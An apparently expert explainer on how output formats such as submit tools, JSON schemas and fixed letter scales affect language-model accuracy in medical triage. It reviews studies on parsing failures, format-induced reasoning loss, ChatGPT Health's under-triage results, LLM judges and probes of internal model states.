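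Triage could have a similar problem. Suppose a service tests the text pattern on 1,000 invented messages, including 100 from patients who need A&E. The parser can't read 50 of the replies, so 95% are valid. But 40 of those 50 are replies to emergencies, because the model tends to abandon the pattern and write "Call 999 now" when a patient is in danger. Among the 60 readable replies to emergencies, 54 recommend A&E and 6 recommend something less urgent.

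The under-triage rate depends on how the researchers treat the 40 unreadable replies:

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Emergencies not recorded as A&E | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| Count them as errors | 46 of 100 | 46% |
| Record Self-care | 46 of 100 | 46% |
| Pick one of the three levels at random | About 33 of 100 | 33% |
| Retry once | 28 of 100 | 28% |
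| Record A&E | 6 of 100 | 6% |

The retry row assumes that half of the 40 become readable, that 18 of those 20 recommend A&E, and that the rest count as errors.

Suppose the same model answers through a submit tool, every answer is valid, and 15 of the 100 emergencies get too low a level. If the researchers drop unreadable replies, the text pattern appears safer, with 10% under-triage against 15% for the tool. But in a service that filed unreadable replies without following them up, 46 emergencies would go without an A&E recommendation, about three times as many as with the tool.

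The text pattern could still be the safer choice if a nurse promptly checked every unreadable reply. The nurse would act on good advice such as "Call 999 now", leaving only the 6 emergencies with a wrong but readable level. Recording A&E for every unreadable reply would also protect the emergency patients among them, but it would send up to 10 others to hospital unnecessarily. That might be acceptable with 50 unreadable replies per 1,000, but at Mistral-7B's failure rate on the Taiwanese notes, it would send more than 200 patients per 1,000 to A&E because of a formatting error.

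Researchers who don't know what a service will do with unreadable replies can report the best and worst cases. *SameFact* (2026), a non-medical study, did this by assigning its invalid answers first to one outcome and then to the other. Only 2 of its 43,200 answers were invalid, so the results barely changed. In the triage example, under-triage with the text pattern would range from 6% to 46%, which is too wide to rank it against a tool with 15% under-triage. The overall validity rate of 95% doesn't show this problem, so a clinical evaluation should also report validity for each severity level, especially for emergencies.

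## Whether the format makes the model reason worse

A valid answer can still be worse than the one the same model would have given in prose. Researchers who think strict formats lower accuracy offer two explanations. One is that keeping track of brackets, field names and permitted values interferes with solving the problem, which *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) calls "goal competition". The other is that the format leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it works through a hard problem by generating intermediate steps. If its output has to begin with `{"severity":`, it must choose a severity level before it has written any of those steps.

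These explanations lead to different advice. If formatting interferes with reasoning, any tool call may reduce accuracy. If the problem is a lack of room to reason, a submit tool should do little harm as long as the model can reason before calling it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, and from JSON in general rather than submit tools, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in triage.

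### The dispute in 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models that are now well out of date. They compared plain text, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON mode, a provider setting meant to ensure valid JSON. For OpenAI's models, JSON mode used function calling. The table shows the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems and on DDXPlus, a test in which the model picks one of 49 diseases for an invented patient:

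| Model | Maths: text | Maths: JSON in prompt | Maths: JSON mode | Diagnosis: text | Diagnosis: JSON in prompt | Diagnosis: JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Part of the loss in the mathematics scores has a simple cause. On another task, joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in text and 1.8% in JSON mode. The team read the JSON-mode outputs and found that every one gave the answer before the reason, which fits the "no room" explanation.

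Parsing errors probably explain another part of the losses. When the prompt specified a JSON schema, Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON had parsing errors, which could account for most of the drop. Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses overall, and they are clearly right about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made almost none.

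In the diagnosis test, all five models did better when the prompt asked for JSON than when they answered in plain text. Tam and colleagues suggest that the structured formats narrowed the choice of answers and that text replies were harder to parse. The gain may therefore reflect fewer unusable answers rather than better medical reasoning.

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding program Outlines, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt points out that one JSON-mode prompt contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the structured answers scored 1 to 4 points higher than the unstructured ones. For the last-letter task, the new prompt included a worked example and a reasoning field before the answer.

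The company stands to benefit from this result, and a 4-point difference on the 150 last-letter puzzles is only six answers. The rerun is weak evidence that enforcement improves reasoning, but it shows that poor prompts caused much of the original loss.

### Separating the instruction from the enforcement

A fairer test keeps the prompt the same and changes only the enforcement. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) did this with six open models and four commercial ones. Each model answered the same questions in free-form text, then with an instruction to use a format, and then with that instruction plus constrained decoding. The drop in performance from free-form text to the instruction is the effect of asking for the format, and any further drop under constrained decoding is the effect of blocking tokens.

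The team tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They counted a right answer as right even if the output broke the format, so the scores measure content and not validity. The table shows the results for JSON, averaged over the three tests, with the models' hidden reasoning turned off. Changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with JSON instruction | Change with instruction and enforcement |
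|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.6% | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | 67.7% | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B (open) | 42.9% | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | 56.2% | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
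| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The open models lost about 5 points on average when instructed to use the format and another 2 when the format was enforced. The other formats showed a similar pattern. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of open model, test and format, and in 36 of these it was already significant with the instruction alone. Better constrained decoding could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

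The three newer commercial models scored no lower in JSON. Lee and colleagues can't tell why, because the companies don't publish their training methods, but the result shows that a model can follow a format without reasoning worse. This may not hold for less common formats. When the team enforced XML on GPT-5.4-nano, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and the model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A hospital that enforces its own notation should check for placeholders like this.

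The open models seem to do worse with the format at least partly because it leaves them less room to reason. The formatted output was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median difference was 162 fewer tokens. A right answer was most likely to become wrong when the format made the output much shorter or much longer. When the team turned on hidden reasoning, most of the loss on the reasoning tests disappeared, even though the prompt still asked for the format.

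Verma (2026), in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", reaches the opposite conclusion, attributing the loss to enforcing the format during decoding rather than to asking for it in the prompt. Both conclusions could be right for the models tested, since enforcing JSON lowered OLMo 3 7B's score by almost 4 points and that of a larger model in the same family by half a point. A hospital that runs an open model can find out which applies to its own system by running the same prompt with enforcement on and off.

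Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the schema can determine whether a call is correct as well as how it looks. They also expect smaller effects on simpler tasks, such as extracting facts from a text.

### Short schemas, long schemas and forced calls

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested function calling. Fan argues that a format does harm only when a model is already near the limit of its ability. On easy school mathematics, asking for JSON changed the scores of four models by at most 4 points. On 100 hard competition problems, a long JSON schema lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 0.6 points, but lowered GPT-4o's by 12.2, GPT-4o-mini's by 28.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 36.2.

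Haiku's loss in Fan's test is probably due mainly to the limit on output length. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, while Lee and colleagues, who found no loss with the same model, allowed 8,192. Fan's schema asked for the known values, the approach, and a series of steps with a check on each, and Haiku hit the 2,048-token limit on 49% of problems. With 8,192 tokens, its loss shrank to 4.7 points.

GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped. To check whether the prompt's length was the cause, Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% in prose and 34.3% in JSON, which is the best evidence here that formatting can directly interfere with reasoning.

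The size of the schema mattered a great deal. In a separate set of runs on the same problems, Fan compared schemas of four sizes:

| Model | No schema | Answer only | One reasoning field, then answer | List of steps | Long schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
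| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model lost more than a point when the schema had one reasoning field before the answer. When the schema had only an answer field, GPT-4o's score fell sharply. The other models' scores did not, perhaps because the prompt only asked for JSON, so they could still write their reasoning outside it.

Sonnet's 93.0% with the long schema is uncertain because Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated that condition, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That is possible, but the drop occurred only with the longest schema, so it could also mean that Sonnet handles long schemas less reliably than the first result suggests.

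Forcing a function call reduced accuracy the most. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems when it reasoned freely and 10% when Fan forced it to call a function. Its typical output shrank from 752 tokens to 328, because it wrote the call's arguments with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, accuracy recovered to 57%, but GPT-4o-mini made the call on only 8 of the 100 problems, so a service that reads only tool calls would have received nothing for the other 92.

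GPT-4o handled the optional call better, writing its reasoning and making the call in the same reply on 70 of the 100 problems. It also scored 57%.

Fan also told the models to reason in prose first and write the JSON afterwards. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it had to do both at once and 89.0% with no JSON at all. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 56.7%, 37.4% and 59.6%. Writing the JSON last recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

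The fall to 10% does not show how much accuracy a model would lose in triage. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, Fan forced the call only on that model, and competition mathematics needs long calculations that a message about a sore shin does not. Stronger models seem to lose much less. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition mathematics problems when it had to use the long schema, though the difference could be due to chance.

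### Clinical reports in prose and in fields

The most relevant medical evidence comes from newer models writing long reports. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 190 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a model played several specialists, who wrote separate opinions, discussed them, and produced a final report. Each model did this once in free-form prose and once with required fields, such as the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diseases), the treatment plan and safety warnings. An LLM judge, adjusted to match physicians' ratings, scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each of eight criteria.

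The format made almost no difference to the overall score. For each model, the structured report scored between 0.045 points lower and 0.064 points higher than the free-form one, while the best and worst models were about half a point apart. The average score for coherent reasoning was 2.822 for free-form reports and 2.819 for structured ones.

Small overall differences can hide larger ones on single criteria:

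| Criterion | Free-form | Structured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and management plan | 2.436 | 2.740 | +0.304 |
| Ranking of the patient's problems | 2.772 | 2.828 | +0.056 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.807 | 2.765 | −0.042 |
| Final conclusion | 1.416 | 1.381 | −0.035 |
| Safety | 2.243 | 2.128 | −0.115 |

A field for the management plan probably prompts the model to write one in detail. But this can't fully explain the scores, because the structured reports also had a field for safety warnings and still scored lower on safety. A clinic might not accept weaker safety advice in exchange for a fuller plan, even if the average score went up.

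The structured version also used more tokens. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model in the study, gained 0.064 points but used 132,100 tokens per case, up from 65,200. Across all eight models, the average rose by about a quarter, from 106,900 to 133,300. Most of these tokens came from many rounds of specialist opinions and discussion, so a single triage answer wouldn't show the same increase.

Bokov and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to format alone, because the structured prompt also had more detailed instructions on clinical reasoning. The judge is another weakness, since its scores differed from physicians' ratings by about 1.1 points on safety and 1.7 on the final conclusion, on a 3-point scale. Averaging over many reports reduces random errors, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias toward one style of report. The study gives no sign that fields damage clinical reasoning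 in these models, but it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

### Choosing tools in plain language

A system with several tools must also choose which to call, and the format may affect that choice. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, compared ordinary tool calls with a text format in which the model lists every tool and writes YES or NO beside each. A parser runs the tools marked YES. Across 6,400 trials with ten models, the text format raised the share of exactly right choices from 69.1% to 87.5%.

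Half of the trials used an imaginary mental-health assistant called Sage, with eight tools. One tool was for safety concerns such as self-harm, and others looked up account information or ended an abusive conversation. The right choice was the safety tool for a message from a user who felt trapped and saw no future, and no tool for a message from a user who was having a hard time but meant to keep trying.

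Johnson and colleagues report that the text format helped in this setting as well as in customer service. But their accuracy figures for Sage with each model combine both formats, so they don't show how large the gain was or whether the text format missed fewer safety concerns. Missing a safety concern matters far more than missing a question about the website.

Two models account for much of the overall gain. Kimi K2 improved by 50 points and Llama 4 Scout by 33, while the other eight improved by about 12 on average. GPT-5 gained 6 points and Claude Sonnet 4 9 points.

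The improvement may come from making the model consider every tool in turn, rather than from plain language. The text format required this, while the tool-call version asked the model to name only the relevant tools. Both prompts asked the model to think first, so the chance to reason before answering is a less likely explanation. A schema with a yes-or-no field for each tool would make the model do the same, but the study didn't test one.

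The two prompts also differed by mistake in one version of the customer-service test, where the tool-call prompt described the tool for recalling a previous conversation as one for website questions. The text prompt described it correctly. The mistake can't explain the main result, because the gain was larger with the original prompts (21.2 points) than with the reworded ones (15.4 points).

These results provide little evidence about a submit tool. The study's tools took no arguments, so the models never had to fill in a condition or a severity level. The study is more relevant to a triage system with separate tools for calling an ambulance, booking a GP and sending self-care advice.

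### Letting the model reason before it submits

The experiments point to the same precaution whichever explanation is right, which is to let the model work out its answer before it has to commit to one. The invented message below needs more reasoning than the one about the shin:

> Flew back from Singapore on Thursday and my left calf has been sore ever since, probably cramp. I'm also getting puffed out on the stairs, which isn't like me.

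A sore calf after a long flight could be a blood clot, and new breathlessness could mean that part of it has reached the lungs. The patient needs A&E, but only the combination of the two symptoms shows how urgent this is. If the severity field comes first, a model without hidden reasoning has to choose the level before it has written down the connection:

```
{
  "severity": "Urgent Primary Care",
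  "rationale": "Calf pain after a long flight may be a clot
                and needs checking today."
}
```

Putting the rationale first, as in the earlier schema, avoids this:

```
{
  "rationale": "Sore calf after a long flight and new
                breathlessness: possible clot in the lungs.",
  "severity": "A&E"
}
```

**A rationale field before the answer** is the simplest remedy because it needs no extra request. Fan's results suggest that one short field can prevent most of the loss. It suits triage, where the reasoning usually fits in a sentence or two. The developer should check the order of the fields in the output, since GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first even though Tam and colleagues wanted the reason first. A tight limit on the field's length could also cut off the reasoning. Kurt allowed 250 characters, which is enough to list the last letters of four names but might be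 too short for reasoning about a patient with several illnesses.

**Reasoning in text and then calling the tool** gives the model more room to reason, so it suits harder cases and models that have no hidden reasoning. Some models can do both in one reply. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 88% this way, about the same as with no tool. Models like GPT-4o-mini, which tend to leave out the call, need two requests, one for the assessment and one to submit it. With two requests, GPT-4o-mini scored 59%, close to its 60% with free reasoning and far above its 10% with a forced call. The second request adds cost and delay.

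**Hidden reasoning before the call** is the obvious choice for models that offer it, because it requires no schema change or extra request. It doesn't always help, though. Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It also needs a generous token limit. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning without reaching an answer, and scored 8.4%. Developers should also check that no other setting turns the reasoning off, as forcing a call does on some Claude models.

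**A second model that only formats the answer** is useful when the first model can't call tools, as with DeepSeek-R1 and t0 in the NHS test. The first model answers in prose, and the second copies that answer into the fields. Tam and colleagues found that this kept nearly all the accuracy of plain text for most models, although Llama 3 8B made some errors in the conversion.

Lee and colleagues report even better results from a second step, which significantly improved on one-step formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and did significantly worse in only 2. But their second prompt included the original question, so the model could solve the problem again instead of reformatting the answer. This may be why OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher on the science questions with two steps than in free-form text. A clinic that wants only formatting should withhold the patient's message from the second step,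 as it should from any second model that reads an answer.

The formatting step also needs a good prompt. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the rules for a LaTeX format but no example, its score on the logic puzzles fell by 36 points, even though the model had already answered in prose. The loss disappeared when the prompt included examples.

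## How a fixed list of severity levels changes triage decisions

A severity field can hold only one of the levels on its list, however well the model reasons before it answers. The effect of such lists became publicly disputed in February 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI had launched the month before. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Other researchers then used the same patients to find out how much of that under-triage came from making a model choose a lettered answer.

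### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The team wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or gender, added a remark that might sway the assessment, or mentioned an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 responses. Every prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters:

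- A: home monitoring is enough
- B: a doctor's visit in the next few weeks
- C: a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency room, now

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to pick a letter even if it would normally ask the patient a question first.

For half of the vignettes, the doctors who set the reference answers accepted two neighbouring letters, such as C or D. Only four vignettes had D as the single right answer. They describe two patients, each with and without measurements. One has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 52% is the share of these patients' 64 responses that gave a less urgent letter than D:

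| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA, so the headline figure, an average of the two, depends heavily on which emergencies were tested. After a reviewer questioned the small sample, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 added responses. Pooling both sets gives a rate of 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss a real emergency, because the mix of cases doesn't reflect how often each one occurs.

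The same reviewer objected to forcing the model to answer with a letter and suggested letting it answer freely, then mapping its answers to the four levels. In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues said they had chosen the letter format deliberately because it made the results reproducible. They confirmed that they had not tried any other prompt and conceded that forcing a choice may change how a model hedges.

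An OpenAI spokesperson similarly objected that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). In a statement to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI's Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

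This argument obviously serves OpenAI's interests, but it is reasonable because a follow-up question can settle whether a patient needs to go to hospital. However, a longer conversation gives a model more chances to make mistakes. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots for services in South Africa, Kenya and India in conversations of several turns with simulated users. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down, an error that a test with one message per patient can't detect.

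### An asthma attack in letters and in prose

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of evaluation format, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The first study used 17 cases that language models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models gave the right level about 6 points more often when they replied in prose to patient-style messages than when they had to follow the exam-style prompt. The most striking result came from one asthma case. The team kept the patient's details the same and asked each model 25 times for a letter and 25 times for a prose answer. The table shows how often it recommended emergency care, which was the right answer:

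| Model | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models were right 0% to 24% of the time when they answered with a letter and 100% of the time when they answered in prose. The exam-style prompt also limited explanations to 150 words and barred models from asking the patient questions, among other restrictions, but none of these had a comparable effect on its own.

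An earlier version of the paper reported only this first study and presented natural interaction as a remedy for poor triage performance. The current version withdraws that as a general claim because the second study, which used the *Nature Medicine* vignettes, suggested the opposite.

### The original vignettes in four formats

For the second study, the team had a language model rewrite all 60 vignettes as a patient might put them, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the sense of urgency. Six models then answered the original and rewritten versions, both with a letter and in prose. An answer counted as right if it fell within the range the original study accepted.

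| Message | Answer | Right | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

With the patient's wording, letter answers scored 5.7 points higher than prose answers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the original wording, the two formats had about equal overall accuracy, which hid the fact that prose answers under-triaged the emergencies twice as often.

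The emergency rates come from the same four vignettes as the 52%, so they have the same weakness. Each model answered each vignette once or twice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. In that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, so 25% is a better comparison for these rates than 52%.

The next table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency department. Two language models acted as judges and converted the prose answers into letters, and where they disagreed, the table gives both counts:

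| Emergency | Original wording, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's wording, prose | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, without | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, without | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

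The asthma result is the reverse of the first study's. Prose had been right every time on the newly written asthma case, but it did worse than letters on both versions of the original case. The jump from 0% to 100% was real for that case and those models, but it doesn't show that prose is better for asthma, let alone for triage in general.

### How "see a doctor today" became an error

The prose answers to the emergencies contained better advice than their scores suggest. When judges rated one of these answers below D, they always chose C. For the DKA patient without measurements, the models typically wrote that this looked like DKA and advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check.

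The scale has no level for this advice, because "today" is sooner than C's 24–48 hours but less urgent than D's "now". The judges chose C because their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore what the patient should do if something changed. That moved the deadline from today to as late as the day after tomorrow. It also left out the prose's instruction to go to hospital if the patient had no way of checking ketones.

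Conditional advice like this was common. In a keyword search of the 720 prose answers to the patient-style messages, 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. For the four emergencies, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. A keyword search is a crude way to count, but even a rough figure of 60% means that one letter often can't express the whole recommendation.

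Whether "see a doctor today" counts as under-triage in an emergency depends on where a list draws its lines:

| List | Level for "see a doctor today" | Same level as "go to hospital now"? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine* study | C, according to the judges | No |
| NHS test by Chan and colleagues | Urgent Primary Care | No |
| *CARE-Bench* | Urgent care | Yes |
| *ALLMTS* | Within 4 or 24 hours | No |

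*CARE-Bench* combines same-day and emergency care in one level, so the DKA answer that counted as a mistake in the replication would probably count as correct there. This coarser list can hide a different error, because a patient who needs an ambulance gets the same label as one who needs to see a GP that afternoon. *ALLMTS* (2026), which describes an automated triage system, uses 14 levels. Several fall between the replication's C and D, including "Call PCP Now" (a call to the patient's own doctor) and a visit within 4 hours.

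A list with more severity levels can show more precisely how soon a patient needs care, but it also gives the model more boundaries to get wrong. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, the level just below an emergency, "urgent-clinician-review", was the least reliable of four. When two models agreed on it, they were right only about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that patients' messages often leave out the details needed to tell this level from the ones next to it, such as whether a symptom is getting worse.

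### How far to trust the judges

The judges turned prose answers into letters, so their errors could look like errors by the models. The judges in the replication, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the patient-style messages. For emergencies with the original wording, the under-triage rate in prose was 46% by one judge's labels and 25% by the other's. The 35% in the table above is the average of the two.

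A doctor on the team then labelled 24 of the answers without seeing the judges' labels. The team had deliberately included many hard cases, and the judges agreed with each other on only 13 of the 24. The doctor's label matched at least one judge's label in 14 of 23 answers and both judges' labels in 4.

The doctor had been answering two questions at once, what the model had recommended and what it should have recommended, so this result does not necessarily mean that the judges misread the model's answers. The doctor then reviewed 15 contested answers, taking the questions separately. The doctor agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended in all 15 cases, and with both judges in 10. The doctor's own choice of what the model should have recommended fell within the accepted range in only 6 of the 15. In the contested cases, then, the doctor mostly disagreed with the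 reference answers, not with the judges' reading.

The doctor also rated 20 of 23 answers as clinically safe, and did not think that the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences clearly needed an emergency department. The original team had cited asthma guidelines to support that patient's D rating, and noted that in the version with measurements, blood-gas and oxygen readings pointed to impending respiratory failure. One doctor's view can't settle who is right. Agreement with "at least one judge" is also an easy standard to meet, because when two judges disagree, an answer can match either of two levels out of four.

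In *CARE-Bench*'s larger audit, two reviewers checked 120 answers that GPT-5.5 had mapped to the paper's four levels. One agreed with the mapping 95.0% of the time and the other 85.0%. They disagreed with the mapping most over answers that combined questions, low-risk advice and a suggestion to see a doctor if things changed. The 10-point gap between the reviewers' agreement rates is larger than the 5.7-point gap between letters and prose in the replication.

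### Changed advice or changed scoring

The replication can't show how much of the gap comes from the judges' scoring and how much from the models giving different advice. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a model that wrote "see someone today" in prose may have judged the patient more urgent when it had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also write that the "identical advice" scores as D when the model gives a letter, which their design can't show.

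The formats differed in other ways. The original prompt asked for an explanation and a confidence score, while the letter-only prompt banned explanations. Letter answers went straight into the results, and only prose answers went to the judges first.

A further experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could show each finished prose answer, without the patient's message, to doctors and to the same model, and ask which letter best matches it. If the doctors and the model usually chose D for the DKA answers, the judges' scoring would explain most of the gap. If they chose C, having to choose a letter must have changed the model's advice.

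### Fewer false alarms, more missed emergencies

A larger test found the same shift toward under-triage in prose. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, combined five public sets of patient messages and vignettes, and used the same four levels from A to D. Twelve models answered 527 cases that had a single right level, once by choosing a letter and once in ordinary conversation. Each model answered every case five times in each format, and its most common level counted. These are averages across the models:

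| Result | Letter | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right level | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| Too urgent | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Not urgent enough | 11.5% | 23.8% |

When models answered in conversation instead of with letters, over-triage fell and under-triage rose for all 12, but average accuracy hardly changed. Which format looked more accurate for a model depended on the errors it made with letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash over-triaged 25.1% of cases with letters, and its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.0% in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model with letters, but its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.9% in conversation as its under-triage rose from 7.1% to 25.6%.

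The averages also depend on the mix of cases. Half of the 527 cases were emergencies, which a model can under-triage but not over-triage. In a GP's inbox, where emergencies are rare, conversation would probably prevent more false alarms and lead to fewer missed urgent cases than these figures suggest.

Scoring could again explain part of the shift. GPT-4.1 assigned a level to each conversational answer. In a sample of 132 answers, it agreed with two human raters 74.8% to 83.8% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 73.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 was about as consistent as a human rater, but the human raters often disagreed about which level an answer recommended. If judges tend to read conditional advice as less urgent, as they did in the replication, measured under-triage would rise even if the models' advice stayed the same.

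### Inside three open models

A follow-up study looked for the format's effect inside the models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the 60 patient-style messages to three small open models and compared letters with prose:

| Model | Right with letters | Right in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
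| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The smallest model did worse with letters and the other two did better, although Qwen's difference could easily be due to chance. The team wanted to know whether the format changes how a model represents the patient's case or only how it turns that representation into an answer. They used three methods to examine the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers a model computes at each token.

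One method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something from those numbers. Here it had to predict whether the accepted answers for a case included D. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team ran the probe on the text of the case and again at the last token before the answer:

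| Model | Case text: letter / prose | Just before the answer: letter / prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Urgency was easy to read from the case text in both the tool-call and plain-text formats. It was harder to read at the point just before the model answered, where accuracy fell to chance for Qwen.

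As the researchers point out, the instruction to choose a letter couldn't affect how a model processed the patient's message, because it came after the message and these models process text from left to right. The match between formats in the case text was therefore to be expected. The drop just before the answer was about as large for prose as for letters, so it can't explain on its own why the two formats gave different results. One possible explanation is that a model writing prose can mention the urgent signs before it names a level, while a model limited to one letter can't.

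The second method, a sparse autoencoder, is an additional network that breaks an internal state into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then see which text activates each feature. The team picked three features per model that respond to medical text. In all 60 cases, these were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose the letter. In both Gemma models, features that respond most to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the total direct influence on the choice of letter. However, the team checked only three of the 16,384 or more features in each autoencoder, so other medical information could still have been present.

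The third method suggests that it was. It used a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal states in words, on Gemma 3 12B. The descriptions of states in the case text were mainly about the patient. Those from just before the answer letter were mainly about the multiple-choice instructions, but all 60 still mentioned medical content as a secondary subject.

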